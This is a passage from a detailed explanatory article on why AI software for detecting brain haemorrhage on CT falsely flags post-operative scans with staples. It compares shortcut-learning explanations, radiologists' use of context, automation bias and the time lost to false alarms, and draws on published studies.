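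Deciding that a flag is false can also be difficult, especially after surgery. In the first Miami case, the radiologist saw both packing material and blood in the surgical bed, and called the flag false because there was no active bleeding. In routine reports, radiologists sometimes dismiss real blood as a normal result of the operation, as Wang and colleagues found with small amounts of subdural blood in Sydney. In Moscow, radiologists missed 12 bleeds that the software had flagged, two of them probably because of surgical changes, according to the study. The Geneva and Basel audits treated the radiologists' final reports as correct. If a report overlooked a little blood beside a craniotomy, the audit would have counted a correct flag as a false positive.

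No reviewer in these audits altered a scan and reran the software. The reviewers could say what lay under a flag or what else was in the image, but they could not check whether the flag would have disappeared without the metal, the streak or the surgical defect.

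## Three explanations of the error, and what each predicts

At least three explanations fit the radiologist's remark. They differ on whether the software would still flag the scan without the staples.

The flag may be a look-alike error, a false positive caused by something harmless that resembles the disease. On this explanation, the network has learned roughly what blood looks like, and it gives the scan a high score because a streak in the image has the density of blood. The staple matters only because it causes the streak. *Tutorial on the development of AI models for medical image analysis* (Kooi, 2022) mentions a similar problem in breast imaging, where software flags cysts that resemble tumours.

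The error may instead come from a correlation shortcut, in which the network relies on a feature because it accompanied the disease in training, whether or not the feature looks like the disease. If many training scans with staples also showed a bleed, the network may have learned to raise its score for staples. It would then raise the score even if the metal caused no streaks.

Or the scan may be an unfamiliar input, a kind of image that was rare in or absent from the training data. A network produces a score for any image, including kinds it was never trained on. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, point out that nothing guarantees performance on variation missing from the training data. The score could be too high or too low, so this explanation alone predicts missed bleeds as much as false alarms. The radiologist mentioned only false alarms, which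 fits the other two explanations slightly better, but missed bleeds are also harder to notice.

### What counts as a shortcut

Only the correlation shortcut is strictly a shortcut, because it is the only case where the network relies on something other than the disease. A network that mistakes a streak for blood is using density, a real property of blood, but lacks the evidence to rule the streak out.

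Many researchers use "shortcut" more loosely. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions. The rule "a bright patch inside the skull is blood" fits that definition if the benchmark contains few streaks. One of the paper's examples is a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin texture, which standard networks classify as an elephant. Texture is a real attribute of elephants, but the networks largely ignore shape. Another example is an abstract pattern that networks confidently label "guitar", which is closer to a case of unfamiliar input.

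*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (Li, Gai and Zhang, 2026) finds no agreed definition of a shortcut and lists three in use: a feature that works on familiar data but fails on changed data, one that is not causally linked to the label, and one that tiny, deliberate changes to the input can disrupt. So when someone calls the staple error a shortcut, it isn't clear which of the three explanations they mean. According to *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026), researchers also call shortcut learning spurious correlation, confounding or Clever Hans behaviour, after a horse that seemed to do sums but was reacting to its questioner's posture.

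### Why training picks up correlations

Geirhos and colleagues illustrate the problem with a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but it did no better than guessing when the shapes appeared elsewhere, because it had learned their positions. It could also have solved the training task by using shape, or by counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller. A test set with the same arrangement cannot show which rule a network has learned.

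Haemorrhage detectors learn in much the same way. Wang and colleagues trained VeriScout, the program tested in Sydney, by minimising cross-entropy, a standard measure of error. For a yes-or-no label it is

L = −(1/N) Σ [yᵢ ln pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) ln(1 − pᵢ)].

Here N is the number of training images, yᵢ is 1 if image i is labelled "bleed" and 0 if it isn't, and pᵢ is the network's score for that image. For an image labelled "bleed", a score of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the sum and a score of 0.1 adds 2.30. Training adjusts the network to make the average as small as possible.

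This formula depends on the pixels only through the scores, so two networks that give every training image the same score have the same loss, even if one responds to blood and the other to something that always accompanies it.

A simplified case shows how reliance on staples could develop. Suppose that one adjustable number, w, determines how much signs of surgery add to the score (on the scale of log-odds). Let sᵢ be 1 for images with such signs and 0 for the rest. The slope of the loss with respect to w is then

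∂L/∂w = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ) sᵢ.

The sum is the network's expected number of bleeds among the post-operative images minus the actual number. If the expected number is too low, training increases w. The calculation is the same whether surgery causes bleeding, bleeding leads to surgery, or both are more common at the same hospital.

Castro and colleagues propose drawing such relations as a causal diagram, with an arrow from each cause to its effect. They test whether the image causes the label by asking whether digitally editing the image before it was labelled could have changed the label. If the blood on a head scan were painted out, a radiologist labelling it by eye would write "no bleed". Painting out a staple would leave the label unchanged, so no arrow runs from the staple to the label. The two are connected through the operation, which puts staples in the scalp, can cause bleeding, and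 may have been a response to an earlier bleed. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh, 2025) describes a similar link for chest drains, which appear in many X-rays of collapsed lungs because doctors took the X-rays after treatment.

Streaks could be different if the people who labelled the training scans sometimes mistook them for blood. Painting out the streak would then change the label. Castro and colleagues warn that a model trained on manual annotations learns to reproduce the annotation process, so a network trained on these labels would learn to make the same look-alike errors.

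### How strongly surgery predicts a bleed

The Sydney sample shows roughly how strong the correlation can be. The paper reports 79 bleeds in its text and 78 in its tables. The counts below use 78, which matches the breakdown by type of bleed.

| | Bleed | No bleed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs of surgery | 20 | 25 | 45 |
| No signs of surgery | 58 | 424 | 482 |
| Total | 78 | 449 | 527 |

Of the post-operative scans, 44 per cent had a bleed, against 12 per cent of the rest. Signs of surgery appeared in 25.6 per cent of the scans with a bleed and 5.6 per cent of those without, so they were about four and a half times as common in scans with a bleed. The 95 per cent confidence interval for this ratio is wide, from about 2.7 to 7.9, because there were so few post-operative scans.

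The rule "surgery means bleed" would catch 20 of the 78 bleeds, a sensitivity of 26 per cent, and would leave 424 of the 449 other scans unflagged, a specificity of 94 per cent. It is useless as a detector because it would misclassify 83 scans, whereas a program that never flagged anything would misclassify 78.

Recognising post-operative scans would still help a network reduce its loss. If 15 per cent of scans show a bleed, a program that gives every scan a score of 0.15 has a cross-entropy of 0.419. If it instead gives post-operative scans 0.44 and the others 0.12, its cross-entropy falls by 6 per cent, to 0.395. Recognising blood perfectly would bring it to zero, so a network trained on such scans can reduce its loss far more by learning what blood looks like than by detecting surgery.

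The slope formula leads to the same conclusion. If every scan scores 0.15, the scores for the 45 post-operative scans add up to a prediction of fewer than seven bleeds. The actual number is 20, so training would increase w. As the network gets better at recognising blood, the total moves closer to 20, and training stops increasing w.

Developers can unintentionally strengthen the apparent link between surgery and haemorrhage by training on a high proportion of scans with a bleed. In the training set that Chilamkurthy and colleagues labelled for their haemorrhage detector, 78 per cent of the scans had a bleed, far more than in ordinary practice. Suppose a developer drew 1,000 scans in this proportion from a population like Sydney's. About 200 of the 780 scans with a bleed would show signs of surgery, compared with about 12 of the 220 without one. Surgery would still be four and a half times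 as common among scans with a bleed, but 94 per cent of post-operative scans would now have one, leaving very few examples from which the network could learn that staples can occur without blood. Labelling each slice separately, as Chilamkurthy and colleagues did, should weaken the effect, because a post-operative scan also contains slices without blood. The reduction may be small, however, since the slices that show staples are often those nearest the operation, where any fresh blood is likely to be.

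### Why networks prefer simple features

How much a network relies on surgery also depends on how easily it can learn to recognise blood. Geirhos and colleagues write that cross-entropy encourages a network to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) describes an extreme case, in which networks were trained on artificial data with several features of differing complexity. Scrambling the simplest feature reduced their accuracy to chance, while scrambling all the complex ones had no effect. However, the simplest feature alone was enough to classify those data perfectly, and surgery is a far less reliable predictor of haemorrhage.

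A network can rely on a feature even when another is more reliable. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) from its availability (how easily a network can extract it). They made images containing a circle and a square, each with a colour that predicted the label, and varied the shapes' sizes. When the circle was large enough relative to the square, a ResNet-18 network relied too much on the circle, even though the square was the better predictor. The haemorrhage detector of Chilamkurthy and colleagues is a modified ResNet-18 that takes images of the same size.

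A staple covers few pixels, but a gap in the skull or a long streak covers more. However, the surgery rule is a much less attractive shortcut than most of those in the literature. In a sample with equal numbers of scans with and without a bleed, it would be right only 60 per cent of the time (the average of 26 and 94). Hermann and colleagues also used equal numbers of images from each class, but in several of their experiments the shortcut was right 85 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent for the better feature.

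LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, study a small network trained on data where the label depends on whether two inputs agree, so neither input predicts it alone. A third input, the shortcut, usually matches the label. They prove that the network learns the shortcut first, and exponentially fast. If exceptions to the shortcut are vanishingly rare, the trained network classifies nearly all the examples that follow the shortcut correctly and nearly all the exceptions incorrectly, even with enough data to learn the true rule had the shortcut been absent. If exceptions make up a fixed share of the data, preliminary evidence suggests that the network eventually learns the true rule as well but retains the shortcut.

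Exceptions are common in the Sydney sample, where 25 of the 45 post-operative scans had no bleed. If the result carries over to larger networks, a detector should recognise blood but still respond somewhat to signs of surgery. *Mask of Truth* reports such a mixture in a chest X-ray model, which seemed to use both the heart and the pacemaker to detect an enlarged heart. That evidence comes from maps of which pixels influenced the model, and these maps may be unreliable.

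Such a leftover response can occur even when the shortcut isn't informative. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, found that ordinary training can use a shortcut even when the true feature fully determines the label. Makar, Packer and colleagues (2021), in *Causally motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*, likewise study cases in which a predictor without the shortcut could do best in principle but does worse in practice.

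The amount of training data matters too. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the labels. The total length is the number of bits needed to describe the model, plus N times the average number of bits needed to correct its prediction for each example. A simple shortcut is cheap to describe but needs more correction. The true feature becomes the better choice when

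N > (extra bits to describe the true feature) / (bits saved per example).

In the Sydney sample, predicting from signs of surgery alone would leave 0.57 bits to correct per scan, and recognising blood perfectly would leave none. If describing blood took 1,000 bits more than describing signs of surgery (an invented figure), the switch from surgery to blood would come at about 1,750 scans. In tests on coloured handwritten digits, the predicted and actual switching points had a correlation of 0.976, although real networks switched gradually.

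More data does not always fix the error. Marty and colleagues also found that with enough data, networks can learn to use a complicated, unreliable cue because it slightly improves their predictions. A haemorrhage detector might likewise improve its predictions by combining the appearance of blood with signs of surgery, because those signs are informative when it is unclear whether a scan shows blood.

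Suppose that a faint bright line is three times as common in scans with a bleed as in scans without. In the Sydney sample, the odds of a bleed were 20 to 25 after surgery and 58 to 424 otherwise. Seeing the line would triple these odds to 60 to 25 and 174 to 424, or probabilities of 71 and 29 per cent. At a threshold of 0.5, a program would flag the line in the first group and ignore it in the second. This assumes that the line is equally strong evidence of a bleed in both groups. It should be weaker evidence near metal, but a network can learn that only from scans with streaks and no bleed.

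The look-alike error and the correlation shortcut can therefore work together, with the streak providing weak evidence of blood and the staple adding enough for the model to report a haemorrhage. Some of this reliance on signs of surgery would be statistically justified. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) calls a feature spurious if it adds information about the label during training, beyond what the true feature provides, but adds none once the model is in use. By that definition, signs of surgery might be spurious at one hospital and useful at another where patients often bleed after operations.

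The training procedure can also affect how much a network relies on a shortcut. Li and colleagues found that random noise in the images increased this reliance, while updating the network on small batches of images reduced it. Two developers could therefore start from the same scans and end up with networks that respond differently to staples.

### When training leaves out post-operative scans

A network can learn that staples accompany bleeds only if its training data contain staples. Developers often remove post-operative scans from these data, as the developers of VeriScout and of the Siemens program tested in Erlangen did. If the removal was complete, the network cannot have learned a correlation shortcut based on staples. Some stapled scans may remain, however, because a patient whose scalp wound was stapled after a fall has not had brain surgery. The removal also makes unfamiliarity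 a more likely explanation of the error, since few or no training scans then contain staples.

Chilamkurthy and colleagues removed post-operative scans from their detector's two test sets, Qure25k and CQ500, but do not report removing them from the training data. If the training data included such scans, the network could have learned the correlation between staples and haemorrhage, and neither test set could have revealed it.

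Because Mousa's article doesn't name the product, nobody can check whether its training data included staples.

### Tests that could separate the explanations

The most direct test is to change one thing in a scan and run the same software again. Removing the streaks but leaving the staples should eliminate a look-alike error, because software with a bone window can tell the staples themselves from blood. It should not eliminate an error caused by a correlation shortcut. Adding streaks to the scan of a patient who has never had an operation should produce a look-alike error but not a shortcut error, unless the network has learned to treat streaks themselves as a sign of surgery.

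Hiding the staples while leaving the streaks is a less conclusive test. Other traces of the operation, such as a gap in the skull, remain in the image and may be enough to sustain a correlation shortcut. A blanked-out strip of scalp is also unfamiliar, so the test needs a comparison with a similar strip blanked out elsewhere.

Retraining with post-operative scans is slower but can help show whether the error comes from a correlation shortcut or from unfamiliar input. Adding such scans in their usual proportions makes staples familiar, but also teaches the network to associate staples with bleeds. Kooi's remedy for such associations is to add images that show the device without the disease. In the Sydney sample, about 120 more post-operative scans without a bleed would bring the share with a bleed down to the 12 per cent found in other patients. Either kind of retraining would reduce a look-alike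 error only if the network could learn to distinguish streaks from blood by shape or position.

The table gives the expected results if only one explanation holds. If more than one holds, the results would be intermediate, such as a score that drops when either the staples or the streaks disappear.

| Test | Look-alike error | Correlation shortcut | Unfamiliar input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staples without streaks | No flag | Flag | Flag possible if staples were rare in training |
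| Streaks without staples or other signs of surgery | Flag | No flag | Flag possible if streaks were rare in training |
| Staples hidden from view, streaks left in place | Flag remains | Flag disappears, unless other signs of surgery are enough | Flag may disappear if the staples were the unfamiliar part |
| Post-operative scans added to training in usual proportions | Fewer false flags only if the network learns to recognise streaks | False flags persist or increase | Fewer false flags |
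| Post-operative scans added to training with extra bleed-free ones | Fewer false flags only if the network learns to recognise streaks | Fewer false flags | Fewer false flags |

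## Studies of how radiologists use context, and where they err

Mousa's article contrasts the software with human readers, who benefit from context. Some of that context is elsewhere in the same scan, where software could also use it. The rest comes from other examinations and documents, such as the surgeon's note of the operation. A better-trained network could learn to recognise a streak if radiologists can do so from the scan alone, but training on images would not be enough if they depend on the operation note.

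### Cues in the scan itself

A radiologist who sees a bright patch at the edge of the brain, beneath a stapled wound, can start by widening the display window. This distinguishes the staple from bone and blood, but not a streak artefact from a bleed.

Shape is more useful for telling a streak from blood. A streak is straight and can cross anatomical boundaries, running from the scalp through the bone and across the brain. Blood spreads through the space it has leaked into. Under the dura it usually forms a crescent along the inside of the skull, and on the brain's surface it fills the grooves. Medmastery's *Common pitfalls of interpreting brain computed tomography (CT) scans* gives similar advice about a dark beam-hardening artefact beside the skull that can resemble an old subdural haemorrhage. The artefact usually has an oddly straight inner border and lies in a hollow of the bone.

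The radiologist also scrolls through the neighbouring slices. Radiology Masterclass, a teaching site, warns against viewing one slice on its own. The streaks may end with the slices that contain metal, as they did in breast CT, whereas a sizeable bleed usually continues through several slices and changes shape gradually. This cue is weaker with a long row of staples, because many consecutive slices contain metal, but the streaks should still shift abruptly as different staples come into view.

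Before a CT scan, the machine takes a flat X-ray called a scout view, which the operator uses to choose where the slices go. Staples appear on it as a line of small bright marks, often over a bone flap, the piece of skull that the surgeon cut out and put back. The radiologist can tell from the staples that the operation was recent. A recent operation explains the metal but also makes real blood more likely.

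All these cues are in the image files, and some software already receives most of them. VeriScout, the program tested in Sydney, uses several display windows and two types of network. One type analyses the whole scan as a three-dimensional volume, as Wang and colleagues explain, and the other analyses a group of slices. The program reports a likely haemorrhage if either result is positive, so a negative result from the whole-volume analysis can't correct a slice analysis that mistakes a streak for blood. The scout view probably doesn't reach the program, because the hospital's system forwards only a suitable series of head images.

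Nobody appears to have measured which of these cues radiologists use on a stapled scalp, or how often the cues fail.

### Information from outside the scan

A radiologist may learn from the request form that the patient had brain surgery two days ago. The operation note lists what the surgeon left in place, such as a dural patch or packing material, both of which were falsely flagged in the audits. An earlier scan can show that a bright spot has been there for years. A later MRI can settle a doubtful case, but the radiologist has to write the first report without it.

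Seyam and colleagues write that the radiologist's judgement rests on "experience, prior studies, and often comparison with MRI". In their Basel audit, scans from other hospitals arrived after the patients were admitted and helped to classify bleeds the software had missed, most of which were no longer fresh. The software never had those scans, so part of the radiologists' advantage in such an audit may come from having more information rather than from reading the image better.

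Loy and Irwig (2004), in *Accuracy of Diagnostic Tests Read With and Without Clinical Information*, reviewed 16 articles in which the same people read the same tests both with and without clinical information. Eleven of the articles measured accuracy by the area under the ROC curve, which reflects how well readers distinguish cases with the disease from cases without it. Clinical information improved accuracy overall and did not significantly reduce it in any article. The benefit was smaller in the ten articles that used real clinical information than in the six that used plausible invented information.

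One possible reason is that real request forms leave out information. *The effect of clinical information on radiology reporting* (Castillo, Steffens and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 20 studies. In one of them, Lacson and colleagues (2018) had four readers compare requests for spine and abdominal scans with the referring doctors' own notes. Missing or wrong details in the request could have affected the interpretation of 135 of the 315 scans. If a request doesn't mention an operation, a radiologist may have to infer it from the staples.

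When readers get the information also matters. In another study from the review by Castillo and colleagues, Berbaum and colleagues (1994) showed nine readers 64 X-rays of children. The area under the ROC curve was 0.675 without a clinical history and 0.745 when readers saw the history first. When they saw it only after inspecting the image, the area was 0.693, not significantly better than with no history. The history seems to have helped mainly by guiding readers' search, and much less by changing their minds about what they had already seen.

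Other results are less favourable. Cooperstein and colleagues (1990) found no significant difference when five readers interpreted 247 chest X-rays with and without a history. *Value of Clinical Information on Radiology Reports in Oncological Imaging* reports that experienced readers benefited less than the one resident who took part. Health Imaging's *What impact do clinical histories have on radiologists' diagnostic performance?* describes mixed findings, including studies in which the history biased readers and led to more false positives.

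Two of the studies that Castillo and colleagues reviewed show how context can mislead. Leslie, Jones and Goddard (2000) gave radiologists 50 CT cases, first with only the patient's name, age and sex, and then with the original request. Nineteen of the 100 reports changed. The request made reports more accurate in ten cases. In five cases it contained wrong information, and in three of those the reports got worse. Babcook, Norman and Coblentz (1993) attached different histories to 50 ambiguous chest X-rays of children. Four readers found significantly more signs of disease on the same normal X-rays when the history suggested bronchiolitis, a lung infection.

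The second experiment suggests that a human reader could make an error similar to the correlation shortcut. A radiologist who knows that a patient has just had a craniotomy expects blood and may be readier to see it in a faint streak. Some of that readiness is justified, as it is with software.

Simple comparisons of reading with and without a history are also flawed. *New methods give better estimates of changes in diagnostic accuracy* argues that they can show an improvement when the truth is the opposite, partly because readers may combine the image and the history badly. The doctor who receives the report may make a related mistake by counting the history twice. For the faint bright line in the previous section, a radiologist who took account of both the line and the surgery would put the probability of a bleed at 71 per cent. If the surgeon treated this figure as evidence from the image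 alone and adjusted it for the operation again, it would rise to 92 per cent. The paper proposes a study comparing the accuracy of final judgements that combine the history with a reading made either with or without knowledge of it.

Few of these studies deal with the head, and only two of the 20 in the later review were solely about head CT. Mullins and colleagues (2002) also examined 561 head CTs and found that radiologists identified stroke with 59 per cent accuracy when the request contained pertinent information and 47 per cent when it did not. But the two groups were different patients, and doctors may find it easier to write an informative request when a stroke is obvious. It is still unknown how much the request form helps a reader to dismiss a metal streak.

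### What radiologists and networks look at

Even with the same image and no patient record, a person and a network can rely on different features. In *Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis*, Makino, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2022) blurred mammograms and checked whether the readings of radiologists and an AI system changed. For soft-tissue lesions, the blurring affected the AI system but not the radiologists, according to a summary from the Association of American Universities. The radiologists relied mainly on brightness and shape, while the networks used tiny details scattered across the image, mostly outside the areas the radiologists found most suspicious. Makino and colleagues could see the difference only when they analysed subgroups of cases separately.

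This is firmer evidence than a reviewer's opinion about a flag, because the researchers changed the image and measured the result. It doesn't show that the details were shortcut features. They could be real signs of cancer that radiologists overlook, since blurring removes those as well as shortcuts. On a head scan, sensitivity to fine detail might help a network recognise the sharp edge of a streak, or it might let the network pick up traces of surgery that no radiologist would count as evidence of blood, so a flag on a real bleed does not prove that the network used the blood.

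### Radiologists' own errors

Radiologists usually report far fewer false bleeds than the software, as they did in Geneva and Moscow. The gap was smaller in Sydney. Measured against a panel of experts, the original radiology reports there had a sensitivity of 0.88 and a specificity of 0.98, or about nine missed bleeds and seven false ones in 527 scans. VeriScout missed six and wrongly flagged 16. Experience seems to matter a great deal, because the first-year resident in the Danish audit wrongly reported a bleed on 9 per cent of the scans without one, a higher rate than several of the audited programs had.

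It is harder to find out how many human errors are due to artefacts. *Pitfalls in the Imaging Interpretation of Intracranial Hemorrhage* (2018) lists beam hardening among the things that can look like blood, along with calcium, some tumours and the iodine-based dye that doctors inject to show vessels. *Is It Intracranial Hemorrhage?*, a teaching presentation, calls telling fresh blood from bright mimics "a common problem in neuroradiology practice". It recommends dual-energy CT, which measures how tissue absorbs X-rays at different energies and can separate blood from equally bright iodine or calcium. Specialists need this extra measurement because density and shape are not always enough. Neither source counts how often radiologists are wrong.

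Studies of trainees count errors but give little information about their causes. *Locations of Misidentified Intracranial Hemorrhage* (2007) summarises a review by W. M. Strub and colleagues of 22,590 head CTs that residents read while on call. Later readings differed from the residents' on 1,037 scans, and 141 of the differences concerned haemorrhage. Most of the missed bleeds were beneath the dura or on the surface of the brain, and the summary does not mention false ones. In *Radiology resident evaluation of head CT scan orders in the emergency department*, residents disagreed significantly with neuroradiologists on 2 per cent of scans, and suspected bleeds were among their most common false positives. According to Diagnostic Imaging, reviewers at a children's hospital in Cincinnati found 143 errors in 3,496 trainee reports. Of the 143 errors, 37 were overcalls, meaning findings that weren't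 there, and 23 concerned bleeding in the brain. None of these figures shows how many residents mistook a streak for blood, so the claim that people avoid this error rests on their low overall rate of false positives.

Radiologists also make the opposite mistake of missing real bleeds, and context can contribute to it. Wang and colleagues don't say how many of the small bleeds in Sydney the original reports dismissed as effects of surgery. *Retrospective analysis and prospective validation of an AI-based software for intracranial haemorrhage*, a study at the Alfred Hospital in Melbourne, reports that Aidoc's software flagged 20 of 2,916 scans that radiologists had classed as negative. Ten of these flags were wrong, six because of artefacts that the radiologists had evidently not mistaken for blood. Nine were real bleeds, and three of the nine matched the expected appearance after an operation.

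Leaving such blood out of a report isn't always a mistake in practice, since a surgeon expects a little of it and may not need to act. But a radiologist who dismisses a bright line as "normal after surgery" uses much the same reasoning whether the line is a streak or blood. Pedrini and colleagues report that a resident in Geneva missed leftover blood after an operation and the software flagged it, along with five of the residents' 11 other missed bleeds. In the German audit, Kundisch and colleagues found 267 bleeds, including 29 that only the software had caught and 33 that only the radiologists had reported. Neither study's total includes bleeds that everyone missed.

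### What a false flag does to the reader

A radiologist who would otherwise ignore a streak may hesitate if software has marked it. In 2021, Savage and colleagues tested how Aidoc's software affected radiologists at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, using 9,954 head scans of 7,371 patients. The radiologists read scans without the software from May to June and with it from September to December, when a pop-up notified them of suspected bleeds. According to AuntMinnie's *Does AI actually improve radiologists' diagnostic performance for ICH?*, their specificity fell from 99.8 to 99.3 per cent with the software, which means false positives rose from two to seven per thousand scans without a bleed. Sensitivity was 98.6 per cent without the software and 98.9 per cent with it. The average time to a finished report on a scan with a bleed was 147.1 minutes without the software and 149.9 minutes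 with it, which is not a significant difference.

The study's design makes it unlikely that the fall came from radiologists accepting the software's false flags. Six reviewers checked the scans on which the report and the software disagreed, and Diagnostic Imaging's *Prospective CT study adjunctive AI triage of intracranial hemorrhages* notes that re-evaluation was mostly limited to those scans. If a radiologist accepted a false flag, the report and the software agreed, so the study would usually have counted the error as a correct detection. The additional false positives that it did count must have come mainly from scans the software had not flagged. Perhaps the radiologists had become more inclined to report bleeds in general, or the patients, who were not randomised, differed between the two periods.

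In Radiology Business' *AI triage system fails to improve radiologist performance or turnaround times*, Savage and colleagues suggest that the radiologists were already too accurate to gain much. They also criticise the pop-up, which was separate from the worklist. Jerome Avondo of Aidoc replied that one hospital's results may not apply elsewhere, that the company had since updated the algorithm, and that such software is mainly meant to catch the rare cases that radiologists miss. He also objected to the time measurement, because doctors often pass on urgent results by word of mouth before finishing the report.

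A laboratory study found a larger effect in a more varied group. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted reader evaluation in acute CT head interpretation (AI-REACT)* (Novak, Shah and colleagues, 2026), 10 radiologists, 15 emergency clinicians and 5 radiographers read 150 head scans twice, first alone and then at least two weeks later with the output of qER. With the software, their sensitivity for haemorrhage rose from 84.6 to 91.6 per cent, but their specificity for critical abnormalities of any kind fell from 84.5 to 78.9 per cent. Across 1,560 readings of the 52 normal scans, that amounts to roughly 240 false positives without the software and 330 with it. The fall in specificity was only just statistically significant. Everyone read with the software second, so practice could also have affected the results.

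This experiment cannot show how readers react when the software flags a staple. Novak and colleagues excluded scans with metal artefacts, clips or shunts, and scans of patients who had had brain surgery, because such features "are known to cause inaccurate outputs" from qER. The readers' false positives therefore occurred on scans without these features, where fewer things could cause software errors than in a hospital.

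Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily. Knowable Magazine mentions a study in which even experienced radiologists became much less accurate on mammograms when they saw incorrect AI predictions. But Nina Kottler, chief medical AI officer at Mosaic Clinical Technologies, says in the same article that a reader who sees "a silly false positive" may conclude that the software is not smart and dismiss it. A flag directly on a staple would be that sort of mistake. Few radiologists would believe it, but they might then pay less attention to the next flag, which could mark a real bleed beneath the wound.

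In one experiment, rejecting correct AI advice reduced accuracy more than accepting wrong advice did. Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024), in *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, had 125 participants look for haemorrhage in 50 head CT cases. Each person read every case in three separate sessions, once without AI, once with a prediction alone, and once with a prediction plus markings on the image. The markings made people less likely to reject correct advice, especially on difficult scans with a bleed.

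Yesil (2026), in *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans*, summarises what appears to be the published version of this trial. Fifty of the participants were expert radiologists. Correct advice with markings multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 1.84 compared with reading alone, which would raise a reader's accuracy from 80 to 88 per cent. The advice was right in 80 per cent of cases, so each participant had about four times as many chances to reject correct advice as to accept wrong advice. The balance of harm between these two errors could differ in a hospital where most flags are false.

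In *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* (2026), Spitzer and colleagues studied how the format of advice from large language models, programs that generate text, affected radiologists' accuracy. Radiologists did best when the advice came with step-by-step reasoning. A list of possible diagnoses, a format they know well, made them more likely to follow wrong suggestions.

### Time spent on false flags

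False flags take up radiologists' time even when nobody believes them. *Deep Learning to Detect Intracranial Hemorrhage in a National Teleradiology Program* (2024) evaluated software on 61,704 head scans from a practice whose radiologists read images remotely. The software had a specificity of 92.1 per cent, but only 2.7 per cent of the scans showed a bleed, so its positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged scans that did show a bleed, was 21.1 per cent. The table shows how long radiologists took to read each group of scans, in minutes and seconds.

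| Radiologist's finding and software's result | Scans | Mean time | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bleed, before the software arrived | 49,007 | 8:25 | 6:48 |
| No bleed, not flagged | 52,281 | 8:38 | 6:53 |
| No bleed, wrongly flagged | 4,464 | 9:40 | 8:07 |
| Bleed, flagged | 1,192 | 13:34 | 12:30 |
| Bleed, not flagged | 384 | 14:23 | 13:35 |

Wrongly flagged scans took an average of 62 seconds longer to read than unflagged scans without a bleed. Over 4,464 wrongly flagged scans, the extra time came to about 77 hours in 14 months. There were 3.7 false flags for every correct one, so the practice spent nearly four extra minutes on false alarms for each bleed the software caught. These figures assume that the flags caused the whole delay. Some of the flagged scans probably contained calcium, artefacts or signs of surgery, which a careful radiologist would have taken longer over anyway.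 To separate the two effects, researchers would have to show radiologists similar scans with and without the flag.

Del Gaizo (2026), in *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, followed this evaluation with an anonymous survey of 65 radiologists who had used the software (Avicenna.ai's CINA, version 1.0). Only 12 thought false positives were rare enough to be acceptable. Many blamed the false positives on calcium in the fold of dura between the two halves of the brain, on artefacts near the skull, or on motion and streaks. Del Gaizo doesn't report whether metal caused the streaks.

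Thirty-three of the 65 respondents said they trusted the software when it agreed with them, and two said they trusted it when it disagreed. Yet 20 agreed that frequent false alarms made them second-guess their decisions, and 21 felt legally vulnerable if they overrode the software. A radiologist can therefore disbelieve a flag and still look again, ask a colleague or write a more cautious report. Four said they checked a scan less thoroughly when the software had found nothing. These answers are opinions and recollections, and people may not notice or want to report that software has influenced them.

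Twelve of the 23 neuroradiologists agreed that the extra time outweighed the benefits, compared with 10 of the 42 other radiologists. Del Gaizo had chosen this as the main question in advance. Neuroradiologists presumably gain less from help with a task they already do well.

In Basel, by contrast, false positives did not disrupt the radiologists' work, Seyam and colleagues write, because they were "easily identifiable". They consider a similar share of false positives an acceptable trade-off, "at least for the radiologist". Basel's software was only slightly more specific than the teleradiology practice's, with 61 false flags per thousand scans without a bleed against 79. But bleeds were five times as common in Basel, and 70.5 per cent of the flags there were correct, whereas the teleradiologists saw nearly four false flags for each correct one. The Basel software also did not reorder the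 worklist, so a false flag could not delay another patient's scan. Seyam and colleagues timed how quickly doctors communicated a bleed and called in other specialists, but not how long radiologists spent on wrongly flagged scans, so they could easily have missed a delay of a minute per scan like the one in the teleradiology practice.

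## Experiments that remove, add or separate the suspected feature

The most direct kind of test changes one thing in an image and leaves the rest alone, as Makino and colleagues did when they blurred mammograms. Many other experiments on shortcut features compare existing images with and without the feature, which is easier, but the two sets usually differ in other ways too.

### Chest drains and collapsed lungs

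The closest tested parallel to a staple is the chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat pneumothorax (a collapsed lung). Like a staple, it is a sign of treatment, not part of the disease. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a network trained on ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). A radiologist reviewing the network's errors noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it had missed had no drain. The radiologist then labelled the test images for drains and found drains in 80 per cent of those showing pneumothorax.

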